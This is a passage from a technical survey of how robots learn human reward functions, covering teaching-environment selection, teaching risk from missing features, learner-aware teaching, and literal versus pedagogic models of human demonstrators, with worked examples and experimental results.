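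Once the robot's policy is fixed, the person faces an ordinary MDP whose transition probabilities are those of the joint game, averaged over the robot's actions. For example, if the robot unlocks doors in a maze while the person pushes a cart, the robot's policy determines which maze the person faces. Each new policy therefore lets the robot observe a demonstration in a new environment.

Kleine Büning and colleagues prove that if the robot can create any transition probabilities, it always has a policy for which the person's optimal response rules out all rewards except those of the form aR + b, where R is the true reward and a ≥ 0. They all lead to the same optimal behaviour in these games, except for the constant reward that results when a = 0.

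A classic way of measuring preferences is to offer a choice between a certain outcome and a gamble. Suppose ending at the dock is worth 1, at the doorway 0.8 and at the staircase −1. The robot lets the person choose between going to the doorway and entering a corridor that leads to the dock with probability p and otherwise to the staircase. The corridor is worth p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, so the person is indifferent at p = 0.9. If the person enters the corridor when p = 0.95 but not when p = 0.85, the robot can infer that the value of the doorway lies between 85% and 95% of the way from the staircase to the dock. More such choices would narrow this range. The robot can't learn the scale or the zero point this way, because multiplying all three values by 2 or adding 5 to each wouldn't change any of the choices.

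The theorem is hard to apply because the ideal policy depends on the reward the robot is trying to learn. Kleine Büning and colleagues show that under the same assumptions the robot can check any particular guess in one episode, but it still needs a good guess. Also, few real robots could create arbitrary transition probabilities.

Their practical algorithm needs less control. After each episode, the robot adds the inequalities implied by the person's response, picks a reward that satisfies all of them, and commits to the policy that would be best under that reward. Average regret falls to zero if every wrong reward that would make the pair cooperate badly conflicts with some response the person might give.

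They tested it in a 7-by-7 maze where the robot could open two of a cell's four doors at a time, and in random environments with 200 states. Within a few episodes, the robot's regret was well below that of a robot that had seen only the response to its first policy. In a second test, the person made mistakes and the robot saw single runs instead of whole policies. Extra runs in the same environment improved the robot's estimate, but runs in new environments improved it much more. These results are averages over only 5 and 10 runs.

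In this game the person does whatever is best given the robot's policy, without trying to teach, and the robot learns by varying that policy. The person doesn't have to choose good demonstrations, but must know what the robot will do throughout the episode, including which doors will open in cells they haven't reached yet.

### Several environments and kinds of feedback

The method that Larian and colleagues published in July 2026 extends SCOT to several environments and four kinds of feedback. Besides giving demonstrations, the person can compare two runs, correct a run or press an emergency stop. For an error-free teacher, each of these gives inequalities of the same form, where τ⁺ is the trajectory the person prefers and τ⁻ the one they reject:

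θ·[φ(τ⁺) − φ(τ⁻)] ≥ 0

An emergency stop, for example, implies that the person would rather the robot stood still from that point on than finished its run.

With unlimited feedback, comparisons narrow the weights the most, because they can rank any two runs, including bad ones. For example, people with weights (0.5, 0) and (0.5, −1) would both demonstrate (2, 0), but they would disagree about whether (1, 1) is better than staying in a corner and earning nothing.

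With limited feedback, demonstrations do better because each one supplies many inequalities. On one small grid, Larian and colleagues tried budgets of 1 to 20 randomly chosen pieces of feedback. Demonstrations left the smallest set of weights at every budget, though comparisons nearly caught up at about 15. In theory, comparisons do better in the long run, but they didn't overtake demonstrations in these tests.

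Their algorithm, hierarchical SCOT, first lists every inequality that feedback in the training environments could supply. It then picks environments one at a time, each time taking the one that adds the most missing inequalities, until the list is covered. Finally, it picks individual pieces of feedback within those environments in the same way.

Larian and colleagues tested the method on 50 versions of a 6-by-6 grid and 50 versions of a grid with lava, keeping 10 of each for testing. The comparison method chose the same amount of feedback at random. The table shows the average number of environments each method used.

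| Feedback | Grid, hierarchical SCOT | Grid, random | Lava, hierarchical SCOT | Lava, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 4.3 | 5.2 | 5.5 | 7.1 |
| Corrections | 6.9 | 7.7 | 6.9 | 7.0 |
| Comparisons | 6.3 | 7.2 | 7.5 | 7.9 |
| Emergency stops | 5.8 | 6.9 | 12.0 | 15.0 |

With hierarchical SCOT, the robot's regret was zero in the ten unseen versions of the plain grid and almost zero in those of the lava grid. Random feedback left more regret in every case. In a set of 50 lava grids that Larian and colleagues map one by one, emergency stops left an average regret of 0.188, while the other three kinds of feedback left none.

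A few well-chosen rooms were thus enough to teach a reward that worked in new rooms of the same kind. Hierarchical SCOT chooses both the environments and the feedback, while the random method chooses neither, so the experiment can't show how much each choice helped. The two methods used fairly similar numbers of environments, which suggests that much of the gain came from choosing the right ones, or from choosing better feedback within them.

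The simulated teacher knew the true weights and never made a mistake. Larian and colleagues leave noisy human feedback to future work.

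## When the robot does not know the features that matter

All of these methods assume that the robot measures everything the person cares about. If the robot on the grid had no staircase sensor, it could match the person's closeness to the dock and the doorway perfectly while driving along the top of the stairs.

### The part of the reward that the features leave out

Abbeel and Ng allow for this by writing the true reward as

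R(s) = θ·φ(s) + ε(s)

where ε(s) is the part of the reward in state s that the robot's features can't express. A policy's value is then θ·μ(π) plus the discounted sum of these leftovers. If no leftover is larger than ε_R in absolute value, their sum lies between −ε_R/(1−γ) and ε_R/(1−γ). Two policies with the same feature expectations can therefore differ in value by up to

2ε_R / (1−γ)

Abbeel and Ng state only that the loss is at most of the order of the largest leftover. Syed and Schapire include this exact term in the guarantee for their algorithm. They define the representation error, ε_R, as the largest leftover under the weights that make it as small as possible.

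With γ = 0.9, a representation error of 0.01 lowers the policy's value by at most 0.2, but a missing staircase feature is much worse. Suppose the weights are (1, 0.5, −1) and the landmarks are far apart. A cell beside the stairs has a reward of about −1, but its other two features are close to zero, so any reasonable weights on them give it a reward of about 0. The representation error is then about 1, and the bound is about 20. This bound is uninformative because rewards here lie between −1 and 1, so the values of any two policies already differ by at most 20.

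Adding features reduces the error. Abbeel and Ng point out that one feature for every combination of state and action can express any reward. *Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower* (2026) makes a similar point about environments with discrete states, but adds that in continuous ones the recovered reward is only as good as the chosen features. On a grid with 100 cells and five actions, using one feature per combination replaces 3 features with 500. With a tolerance of 10% and 95% confidence, Abbeel and Ng's bound on the number of demonstrations rises from about 2,900 to about 990,000. The robot also can no longer generalize, because what it learns about one cell beside the stairs does not apply to the next.

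### Teaching risk

Haug and colleagues use a matrix A to describe what the robot can see. The true features of a state are φ(s), but the robot sees only Aφ(s). The matrix may drop some features or combine them, as a sensor would if it detected landmarks but couldn't tell the dock from the doorway.

Some changes in the true features make no difference to what the robot sees. These are the vectors v with Av = 0, which make up the kernel of A. Haug and colleagues scale θ to length 1 and define the teaching risk as

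ρ(A; θ) = the largest value of θ·v, over all v in the kernel with length at most 1

This is the length of the part of θ that A hides. The weights (1, 0.5, −1) have length 1.5, so scaling them to unit length gives (0.67, 0.33, −0.67).

| What the robot senses | Teaching risk |
|---|---|
| Dock, doorway and staircase | 0 |
| Dock and doorway | 0.67 |
| Dock and staircase | 0.33 |
| Staircase, and the sum of dock and doorway | 0.24 |
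| Doorway only | 0.94 |
| Only the total reward, θ·φ(s) | 0 |

The last robot has a single sensor and can't tell most situations apart, but the differences it misses don't affect the reward.

The teaching risk bounds how much worse the robot can do than the person. Let d be the person's feature expectations minus the robot's, measured in the true features, so that θ·d is the difference in value.

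1. If the robot matches the person exactly in its own view, then Ad = 0. The difference d is in the kernel, so |θ·d| is at most ρ times the length of d.
2. If the match is only approximate, with ‖Ad‖ < ε, split d into a part in the kernel and a part perpendicular to it. The first part still contributes at most ρ times the length of d.
3. Let σ be the smallest factor by which A multiplies the length of a vector perpendicular to the kernel. The second part of d is then shorter than ε/σ, and since θ has length 1, it contributes less than ε/σ.

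If D is the largest distance between the feature expectations of any two policies, this gives

|θ·d| < ε/σ + ρD

More demonstrations and better matching can shrink the first term but not the second.

The bound is often pessimistic because ρ doesn't depend on the building. Suppose the staircase is right next to the doorway, so the three routes have true counts (dock, doorway, stairs) of (2, 0, 0), (1, 1, 1) and (0, 2, 2). The person likes the dock and the doorway equally and dislikes the stairs just as much, with weights (0.5, 0.5, −0.5). The routes earn 1, 0.5 and 0, as in the original example. A maximum-entropy robot without a staircase sensor sees average counts of (1.32, 0.68) and infers weights of (0.25, −0.25). It wrongly concludes that the person dislikes the doorway, but it still picks the best route, so the loss is zero even though the teaching risk is 0.58.

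The mistake matters in a second building, where the stairs are far away and the robot can choose between (1.5, 0) and (0, 2). The robot goes to the dock and earns 0.75, but the doorway would have earned it 1. If the robot had a staircase sensor, the person could correct the mistake with demonstrations in the second building. Without the sensor, the robot sees someone who avoids doorways in one building and seeks them out in the other.

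A missing feature can also make good behaviour look bad. Haug and colleagues prove that whenever ρ is above zero, the truly optimal policy is suboptimal under every reward the robot can express, other than one that is zero everywhere. For some weights of length 1, though, it falls short of the best policy by at most

D‖A‖ρ / √(1−ρ²)

where ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which A can lengthen a vector. If the teaching risk is small, expert behaviour therefore still looks nearly optimal to the robot under some reward. The proofs assume that the set of achievable feature expectations has a smooth boundary. In a finite environment this set has corners, which is why the best route could look optimal to the robot without a staircase sensor.

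### A corridor with two identical-looking ends

Haug and colleagues show how a missing feature can change which demonstration is best. Their example is a corridor of five cells with rewards of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 from left to right. The robot starts in a random cell and must move left or right at every step. Its only sensor detects whether it is in the middle cell. That cell's reward is zero, so the sensor gives no direct information about reward, and the teaching risk is 1, the highest possible.

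An expert goes right as quickly as possible and then alternates between cells 4 and 5. The mirror image of this policy goes left and alternates between cells 1 and 2. Both policies cross the middle cell equally often and equally early on average, so the robot computes the same feature expectations for both. A robot that matches features might adopt either policy.

Suppose the person instead goes to the middle and alternates between cells 3 and 4. The robot might then alternate between cells 3 and 2, which also looks the same to it. The table gives the average discounted reward of each policy with γ = 0.9.

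| Demonstration | Reward if the robot copies it | Reward if the robot adopts the mirror image |
|---|---|---|
| Go right, alternate between 4 and 5 | 6.20 | −6.20 |
| Go to the middle, alternate between 3 and 4 | 2.09 | −2.09 |

The robot cannot learn from either demonstration which end of the corridor is better. The one that earns less reward only limits the damage if the robot guesses wrong. In the earlier examples, by contrast, a person departed from expert behaviour to teach the robot more about the reward.

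Whether that is worth doing depends on what the person wants to avoid. If the robot is equally likely to adopt either policy, it earns zero on average after either demonstration. In a cooperative game, the reward from the demonstration counts too. If the two phases carry equal weight, the worst possible total is zero for both demonstrations, and the best is 12.4 for the expert demonstration and 4.2 for the milder one. The milder demonstration has the better worst case only if the robot's phase carries more weight than the person's, as it would if the robot worked for much longer.

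The corridor also shows a problem with the teaching rule of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, which penalizes a route for missing the target in any feature. If the robot can't see some of those features, the person gives up reward to match counts that the robot never computes. To apply the rule sensibly, the person would have to know A and measure the distance in the robot's view.

### Giving the robot a new feature

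If demonstrations can't convey what matters, the person can instead improve what the robot can observe. Haug and colleagues model this as adding a row to A, such as by installing a sensor. In the corridor, a sensor for cell 5 lowers the teaching risk only from 1 to 0.77, but it solves the problem completely. Only the expert's policy visits cell 5 as early and as often as possible, so a robot that matches the expert's visit count for that cell has to drive like the expert.

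If the person could add any feature, the best choice would be θ·φ(s), which amounts to telling the robot the reward function. Haug and colleagues rule this out by allowing only features from a fixed list. Their algorithm adds the feature that lowers the teaching risk the most, lets the robot learn from demonstrations again, and repeats. For example, if the robot on the grid senses only the doorway, adding either a dock sensor or a staircase sensor would lower the risk from 0.94 to 0.67. A sensor for how much closer the robot is to the dock than to the staircase would lower it to zero, because the person cares equally about approaching one and avoiding the other.

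The 100 experiments used 20-by-20 grids with 100 true features, one for each block of four cells. In each experiment, the teacher could choose from 70 randomly selected features. Choosing features by teaching risk worked significantly better than choosing at random. It did slightly worse than simulating the robot's learning for every candidate feature, which took far longer. On a smaller grid with a few valuable cells and a few obstacles, the algorithm usually started with a feature for one of those cells.

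In a separate test, Haug and colleagues gave robots random views of the 20-by-20 grids. Robots with a lower teaching risk performed more consistently, but many with a high risk also did well, especially when there was little discounting. In that case, a robot needs to know about only one good place, even a distant one. With heavier discounting, it needs to know about the good places nearby.

The teacher in these experiments has to know θ and the kernel of A, but not which algorithm the robot uses to match features. The simulating teacher also needs to know the algorithm. In practice, a person knows what they want but may have little idea what the robot can't see. The robot knows A but not what the person wants, so neither can calculate the teaching risk alone.

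### A learner with limits of its own

A robot may also see every feature but be unable or unwilling to match some of them, like the learner in *Learner-aware Teaching*. The learner's constraints can represent physical limits, safety rules or a view of the world that differs from the teacher's. In one version, the learner chooses the permitted behaviour whose feature expectations are closest to the teacher's.

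Suppose a safety rule keeps the robot away from the dock, so it can only take the (0, 2) route past the doorway, stay in the corner with counts of (0, 0), or mix the two. The person's weights are (1, 0.8). If the person demonstrates (2, 0), the closest permitted counts are (0, 0), so the robot stays in the corner and earns nothing. The robot would earn 1.6 if the person demonstrated (0, 2) instead, because it can copy that route. A teacher who knows the constraints can always do at least as well as one who ignores them, by demonstrating the best behaviour that the learner is permitted to copy.

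The experiments used 10-by-10 grids with objects worth 1, 0.9 and 0.2. Five simulated learners avoided progressively more of the cells near the two most valuable kinds of object. These constraints were strong preferences rather than absolute rules. The table shows the average reward each learner earned afterwards.

| Learner | Teacher ignores the preferences | Teacher accounts for them |
|---|---|---|
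| 1 (avoids nothing) | 7.99 | 8.00 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 7.20 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 4.86 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 3.15 |
| 5 (avoids the most) | 0.00 | 1.30 |

A teacher who ignores the learner's preferences collects only the most valuable objects, so a learner that avoids those objects gets no evidence that the others are worth collecting and ends up with almost nothing.

This teacher needs to know the learner's preferences in full. *Learner-aware Teaching* also describes two teachers that discover the learner's hard constraints by watching its response to each lesson. One keeps track of which feature expectations the learner might still be able to match, and demonstrates the best of them. The other starts from the learner's latest behaviour and demonstrates something slightly better. On 10-by-10 grids, a learner whose teacher knew the constraints earned 7.62, and one whose teacher ignored them earned 3.94. With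 the first adaptive teacher, the learner reached 7.50 after three rounds but fell to 6.85 by the end, because approximation errors accumulated in the teacher's estimate of the constraints. With the second, it reached only 6.14 after three rounds but ended at 7.64. Both teachers knew that the learner would pick the closest match and observed its exact feature expectations after every round, whereas a person watching a few runs could only estimate them roughly.

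### Showing the robot what a feature means

Haug and colleagues' teacher picks new features from a list, but someone has to define each one first. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, let the person define a feature by moving the robot. To teach a robot arm about closeness to a laptop, the person places the robot's hand above the laptop and moves it steadily away. This movement is called a feature trace, and the person gives several from different heights and in different directions.

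A trace shows only that each position has a higher feature value than the ones after it. The person doesn't have to assign numbers to positions, which people find hard to do reliably. A trace with 31 positions, about the average in the experiments, provides 465 comparisons, one for each pair of positions. The robot trains a small neural network to agree with these comparisons and to give all the starting positions similar values and all the end positions similar values. It then adds the network's output to its list of features and learns a weight for it in the usual way.

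The robot can also detect that a feature is missing. When the person pushes the arm, the robot works out how the push changed the features it knows, and then finds the smallest push that would have changed them by the same amount. Suppose the robot knows only about height above the table, and the person pushes it sideways, away from a laptop. The push was much harder than the small change in height required, so either the person is very imprecise or they care about a feature the robot doesn't know. The robot estimates the optimality parameter λ by comparing the two pushes, and it asks for feature traces if the estimate is too low.

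Bobu and colleagues tested the method on a real robot arm that lacked one of the features in the true reward. They compared it with a version of maximum-entropy IRL that used a neural network to learn the reward directly from demonstrations. The network received more data, but the reward learned from feature traces was closer to the true one for every amount of data they tried, up to ten traces or demonstrations.

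In another experiment, 12 novices taught three features in a simulator, using a mouse because of the pandemic. When the robot was missing only one feature, the novices' features still led to a better reward than the one the network learned from an expert's demonstrations on the real arm. When the robot had to learn every feature from scratch, the novices' features gave no reliable advantage. Errors in several features probably added up, although the mouse may also have made it hard to give good traces.

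The person has to know which feature is missing and where its value is high or low, but doesn't need to know how the robot learns. The study's participants all had technical backgrounds and were told which features to teach. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that a feature as abstract as comfort could be hard to teach this way.

### Asking about neglected features

Recent work often uses language models to suggest features, so a robot may have too many candidates rather than too few. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek et al., 2025) describes a robot arm that represents the scene by 19 numbers, most of which are irrelevant to any one request. With only a few demonstrations, the robot can easily mistake a coincidence for a preference. A language model reads an instruction such as "Stay away from my laptop" and marks the relevant numbers, and training penalizes the learned reward for responding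 to the others. The method performed up to 15% better than earlier methods that combined demonstrations with language, and needed up to 4.7 times less data. The person must be able to say what matters, but can be vague, because the language model also uses the demonstration to interpret the instruction.

Even a robot with the right features may misjudge how much one matters if the person neglected it while demonstrating. Someone who concentrates on keeping a cup upright may pass a laptop at varying distances, and the robot can't tell whether they don't care about the laptop or weren't paying attention to it. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) give each feature its own optimality parameter to represent that people may demonstrate some features less carefully than others. Their robot looks for features that vary unusually widely between demonstrations, then names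 those features and asks for new demonstrations that take them into account.

In a study with 12 people and a real robot arm, demonstrations people gave when the robot named the neglected feature raised the quality of its choices by 0.021. On this scale, 1 is the full range between the worst and best test trajectories. Demonstrations given without guidance lowered quality by 0.018, and those given after watching the robot's current behaviour lowered it by 0.016. The difference was statistically significant but small. The result shows that naming features helps people teach, but because the robot always named the right feature, the study did not test whether it can find that feature itself.

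The same researchers' follow-up, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), has the person choose between two trajectories instead of giving the extra demonstrations. The robot keeps what it learned about the features that the person demonstrated well, discards what it inferred about the neglected ones, and assumes that irrelevant features have weights near zero. It then focuses its questions on the neglected features. In simulations with few questions, this approach did up to 30.8% better than a standard method that started from everything the robot had inferred.

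With both methods, the person only has to understand the names of the features, because the robot works out which ones need attention. But the robot can ask only about features on its list of candidates. If the list includes the dock and the doorway but not the staircase, the robot will never ask about the staircase.

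## When the robot expects to be taught

Under the teaching rule of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the person teaches, but the robot still expects someone who is only trying to earn reward. A robot could instead expect to be taught, and interpret the person's route by comparing it with others that would have taught something else. In theory, the same demonstration can then convey more. This has worked less well with real people, because they don't teach exactly as the robot expects.

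### Literal and pedagogic players

In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) call a person literal if they simply pursue reward, and pedagogic if they choose demonstrations based on what a literal robot, which expects a literal human, will infer. A pedagogic robot expects a pedagogic human. In the table, P(θ) is the robot's prior, and ∝ means "proportional to", so each right-hand side needs rescaling to make the probabilities sum to 1.

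| Player | Formula |
|---|---|
| Literal human, H₀ | P(τ given θ) ∝ exp(λ θ·φ(τ)) |
| Literal robot, R₀ | P(θ given τ) ∝ H₀'s probability of τ given θ, times P(θ) |
| Pedagogic human, H₁ | P(τ given θ) ∝ R₀'s probability of θ given τ |
| Pedagogic robot, R₁ | P(θ given τ) ∝ H₁'s probability of τ given θ, times P(θ) |

The first row is the maximum-entropy model, so a robot that fits θ by matching features is a literal robot. The teaching rule describes a pedagogic human who also cares about the reward earned while teaching.

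*Showing versus Doing* uses the third formula with an exponent α on the right-hand side. At α = 0 the teacher picks at random, and as α grows the teacher more reliably picks the most informative option. In the paper's example, the concept is even numbers. Random draws from a fixed list of even numbers are equally likely to produce 2, 2, 2 and 2, 18, 202, but a learner who saw 2, 2, 2 would probably conclude that the concept was "the number 2".

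### One round of reasoning

In Milli and Dragan's illustration, a person can reach a goal by crossing the grass or following the pavement. The robot knows that the pavement is fine and has to infer whether the grass is too. Suppose it starts with even odds that the grass is fine, and both routes are equally quick.

1. A literal human crosses the grass half the time if it is fine, and never if it is off limits.
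2. A literal robot that sees the person on the pavement compares 1/2 (grass fine) with 1 (grass off limits). It gives the grass a probability of (1/2)/(1/2 + 1) = 1/3 of being fine. If it sees the person on the grass, it is certain.
3. A pedagogic human who knows that the grass is fine looks at what the literal robot would conclude. Crossing the grass would give the truth a probability of 1, and taking the pavement would give it 1/3. This person therefore crosses the grass with probability 1/(1 + 1/3) = 3/4.
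4. A pedagogic robot that sees the person on the pavement compares 1/4 with 1, and gives the grass a probability of 1/5 of being fine.

Another round lowers the last figure to 1/7, and the next to 1/9. In the limit, taking the pavement means "keep off the grass".

The robot now decides whether to take a shortcut across the lawn, which gives a reward of 3 if the grass is fine and −1 if it isn't. Crossing is worthwhile when the probability that the grass is fine exceeds 1/4. Both robots cross after seeing the person on the grass, but only the literal robot crosses after seeing the person on the pavement.

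| Robot | Human | Robot's average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic | Pedagogic | 1.125 |
| Literal | Pedagogic | 1 |
| Literal | Literal | 1 |
| Pedagogic | Literal | 0.75 |

Milli and Dragan prove that the four pairs come in this order, allowing for ties, in every game where both players receive the same payoff. Write U for that payoff. They assume that each robot is the best response to the human it expects, and that the pedagogic human does at least as well with the literal robot as the literal human does. Then

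U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁)

The first inequality holds because R₁ is the best response to H₁, the second because H₁ improves on H₀ when the robot is R₀, and the third because R₀ is the best response to H₀. So a robot that interprets a teacher literally does at least as well as one that expects a literal person to teach. In the example, the pedagogic robot mistakes an arbitrary choice of the pavement for a warning.

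Besides the ranking, a designer choosing which robot to build needs to know how often people teach and how closely their teaching follows the formula. In the example, switching to the pedagogic robot gains 0.125 if the person teaches and loses 0.25 if they don't, so the switch helps on average only if more than two thirds of people teach. If the shortcut gained 2.2 instead of 3, the switch would gain 0.225 or lose 0.05, and it would help on average even if only a fifth of people taught.

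### What people do when they show

*Showing versus Doing* reports two experiments, each with 60 people recruited online. In the first, participants moved around a grid with three possible goals. The "do" group earned a bonus for reaching the right goal, while the "show" group's bonus depended on how well a partner did after seeing their moves.

The show group tended to choose routes that revealed their goal early, even though reaching the goal would have revealed it anyway. For two of the goals, the show group entered from the more revealing side an average of 1.82 times in three attempts per goal, compared with 1.05 times for the do group.

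The second experiment is closer to inferring reward weights. The grid had orange, purple and cyan tiles and a goal worth 10 points. Each colour was either safe (0 points) or dangerous (−2 points), giving eight possible reward functions. Everyone earned points for their own route. The researchers told the show group that another person would watch the route and then play on a different grid, and that this person's points would count towards the demonstrator's bonus. The two therefore shared a payoff, as the players do in CIRL.

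The do group took efficient routes. People in the show group wandered through several safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when safe white ones were available, and went back and forth over the same tiles.

| Average | Do | Show |
|---|---|---|
| Variety of coloured tiles visited (entropy) | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Share of visits to coloured tiles, after the first | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Tiles revisited | 0.10 | 1.38 |

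All three differences were statistically significant. A standard IRL algorithm learned better from the show group's teaching trajectories, although it assumed that people were only doing the task.

The two groups earned about the same number of points. Detours over safe tiles didn't lose points, so the experiment shows that people teach when teaching doesn't reduce their reward. It doesn't measure how much reward they would give up to teach, which is the trade-off that η controls in the teaching rule. The participants also believed they were teaching a person, and might treat a robot differently.

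### A literal robot with real teachers

Milli and Dragan used the demonstrations from the second experiment to test both robots. Each robot initially assigned equal probability to the eight reward functions, updated its belief by Bayes' rule, and guessed the most probable one. To model a pedagogic human, they added a bonus to the reward at each step, equal to κ times the increase in the literal robot's probability for the true reward. This bonus serves the same purpose as the penalty weighted by η, but it depends directly on the change in belief instead of on a distance between features.

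With simulated people who followed these models, the pedagogic robot did better than the literal one when the person taught. With the real demonstrations, the order from most to least accurate was:

1. Literal robot, people asked to show
2. Pedagogic robot, people asked to show
3. Literal robot, people asked to do
4. Pedagogic robot, people asked to do

The literal robot performed better with both groups of people. The gap between the first two pairs was not statistically significant, so the data don't establish that expecting to be taught makes a robot worse with people who are trying to teach. But the advantage predicted by the simulation did not appear. The gap between the first and last pairs was significant, which is consistent with the theorem.

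Part of the explanation is that some people in the show group didn't really teach. The literal model was the better fit for 89.7% of the do group, but the pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70% of the show group. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group in which 70% of people taught, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed.

They also tried a model in which each person follows the pedagogic model for a fraction of their moves and the literal model for the rest. A fraction of one half fitted the group best, and the pedagogic robot was 97% accurate with people simulated this way. But the fraction varied a lot from person to person, and when the simulation used each person's own fraction, accuracy again fell to 90%. The pedagogic robot would still have been more accurate than the literal one, so people must also have departed from the model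 in ways that neither mixture captures.

Better predictions of people's behaviour may not solve this. Giving the pedagogic robot the mixed model, which fitted the demonstrations far better, didn't improve its guesses. Milli and Dragan explain how this can happen with an example of nine people who each choose one of three demonstrations:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three people who want A | 2 | 1 | 0 |
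| Six people who want B | 0 | 2 | 4 |

One model matches these frequencies exactly. Another swaps the second and third columns for people who want B. The nine choices are four times as likely under the exact model. But a robot that starts at even odds gives the nine true goals a combined probability of 0.125 with the exact model and 0.148 with the wrong one. Only the second demonstration is ambiguous, and two of the three people who chose it wanted B. With the wrong model, the robot gives B a probability of two thirds after seeing that demonstration, which makes up for a prior that understates how common B is. With the correct prior, the exact model would give the true goals the higher probability, but a robot seldom knows that prior.

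### Is the robot's mistaken belief a defect?

The literal assumption is mostly a safeguard for a robot that learns from strangers. The robot can still benefit from a person who teaches well, and it doesn't treat an arbitrary choice as a message. Cooking simulations by Malik and colleagues support this. The researchers trained robots to expect either error-free teaching or error-free expert behaviour, then paired them with several simulated people. The table shows how often each pair made the correct recipe out of four.

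| Simulated person | Robot expects teaching | Robot expects an expert |
|---|---|---|
| Teaches, no mistakes | 100% | 100% |
| Teaches, some mistakes | 96.1% | 97.2% |
| Expert, no mistakes | 74.3% | 69.8% |
| Expert, some mistakes | 35.7% | 37.8% |

The person's behaviour mattered far more than the robot's expectations. The literal robot's lower score in the third row is presumably due to chance, because it is the best response to an expert and should do at least as well.

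This protection depends on the teaching improving on expert behaviour, which a badly chosen η can prevent, and on the robot expecting some mistakes.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac raise a more serious objection, which is that a literal robot can be impossible to correct. In their example, a person and a robot take turns adding blocks to a stack of two. Shape A needs two more blocks beside the stack. Shape B needs one beside it and one on top, in either order. A literal person who wants A always places a block beside the stack, and one who wants B does so half the time. If the robot's initial probability for A is b, then after seeing a block placed beside the stack it becomes

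2b/(1 + b)

This probability can't exceed 1/2 if b is below 1/3, however rational the robot assumes the person to be. With b = 0.2 it rises only to 1/3, so the robot puts its own block on top and completes B. If the person puts a block on top instead, the robot completes B from the other side, so no move gets the person shape A.

A pedagogic robot would infer A from a block placed beside the stack, because someone who wanted B could have made a clearer move by putting the block on top, which fits only B. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that this responsiveness gives people more control over the robot even when its model of them is inaccurate. Their point is fair for a robot with a strong wrong belief and little time to learn. But the same responsiveness makes the robot on the lawn overreact to a literal person, so it gives control only to people who know how the robot will interpret their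 moves.

Telling people how the robot interprets them might help. In a pilot study by Malik and colleagues, 12 people cooked with two virtual robots, after being told that one was a "student" that expected to be taught and the other an "observer" that didn't. Over all tasks, the student robot was only marginally more successful (p = 0.08). The robots did about equally well with two to four possible recipes, but the student did significantly better with five. Each person did one task per robot with each number of recipes, so the result for five recipes is based on 12 attempts with each robot. Ten of the 12 participants preferred the student.

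### Solving the game without matching features

A pair could also compute good strategies for the game directly, without the feature-matching shortcut. Four methods do this. They don't need the reward to be linear in known features, but they do need a finite list of possible rewards. Such a list is convenient when the possible rewards are recipes, but it grows quickly when they are combinations of weights. If each weight can take 21 values between −1 and 1, three weights give 9,261 candidates and ten give about 17 trillion. Feature matching handles continuous weights directly.

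The earliest of the four is due to Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*. They assume that the person is noisily rational about the whole collaboration. The person sees the robot's next action, knows or can estimate its belief b, and picks an action with probability

P(a^H) ∝ exp(λ Q(s, b, a^H, a^R; θ))

where Q is the total reward the pair can expect from then on. Q includes the benefit of a better-informed robot, so teaching emerges without a separate term such as η. The robot is called pragmatic because it interprets each action with this formula in mind.

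The definition is circular, because Q depends on how the robot will interpret the action, and the interpretation depends on Q. Fisac and colleagues work backwards from the last step and, at each step, find an interpretation and a choice rule that are consistent with each other. They tested this method on a kitchen game with four recipes.

| How rational the person is | Success with standard IRL | Success when both players reason this way |
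|---|---|---|
| λ = 1 | 23.5% | 29.2% |
| λ = 2.5 | 37.8% | 70.3% |
| λ = 5 | 45.6% | 97.3% |
| Perfectly rational | 70.8% | 100% |

The two columns differ in both the person's behaviour and the robot's, so the gain can't be credited to the robot alone. The method also has to plan over beliefs, which limited it to small problems like this one.

Malik and colleagues made that planning much cheaper with a change to the Bellman update, the step in which a planner computes the value of acting now from the value of acting later. The coordinator in the original reduction has to consider every possible rule for the person. But the planner already knows what the robot would do after each human action, since that is part of the robot's plan. For any θ, it can therefore calculate what each action is worth to the person:

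Q(s, a^H) = average over next states s′ of the value, in s′, of the robot's plan after a^H

Here s includes θ. The planner keeps only the person's best action and discards the other rules. In the earlier example with ten candidate rewards, this cuts the options at each step from about 49 million to five. Malik and colleagues prove that this never discards the optimal solution. The person doesn't have to be perfectly rational, because the planner can use any known rule that turns these values into action probabilities, including the formula of Fisac and colleagues.

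With two ingredients and three recipes, the old method took 395 seconds and the new one 0.11. With four or more recipes the old method ran out of memory, while the new one solved problems with up to six recipes in under half a second. Approximate versions handled seven ingredients and solved a problem with about 10 billion states, though these problems are still far simpler than what a robot would face in a real kitchen.

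In July 2026, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac described games that need no planning over beliefs, because one human action can settle the robot's uncertainty. Their algorithm works out what a literal human would do, how a slightly noisy literal robot would respond, and which actions would then be best for a person with each goal. It then checks two conditions:

- No action is best for two different goals.
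- Every signalling action still allows the pair to earn as much as if the robot had known the goal all along.

If both hold, the robot just looks up which goal the action stands for, and the resulting strategies are optimal for the rest of the game. The computing time is proportional to the number of goals times the number of actions each player has, and is about as long as solving the problem with a robot that already knows the goal.

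These conditions are hard to meet. With five possible moves, a person can signal at most five goals in one step. The second condition also excludes games where the person must give up some immediate reward to teach, such as the one with paperclips and staples, which are the games the teaching rule is meant for.

The proof applies in the limit where the person never makes a mistake, and this matters a lot in the block game. With the literal robot's noise setting from the paper's plots, a pragmatic robot that starts with a 20% belief in A reaches 71% after the signal if the person has λ = 5. If λ = 1, it reaches only 31% and builds the wrong shape. If the robot starts with a 1% belief in A, λ would have to be about 270 for it to end up favouring A. In that case, someone who wants B has very little reason to prefer the top, so the robot learns little from a block at the side unless it assumes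 the person is almost perfectly precise.

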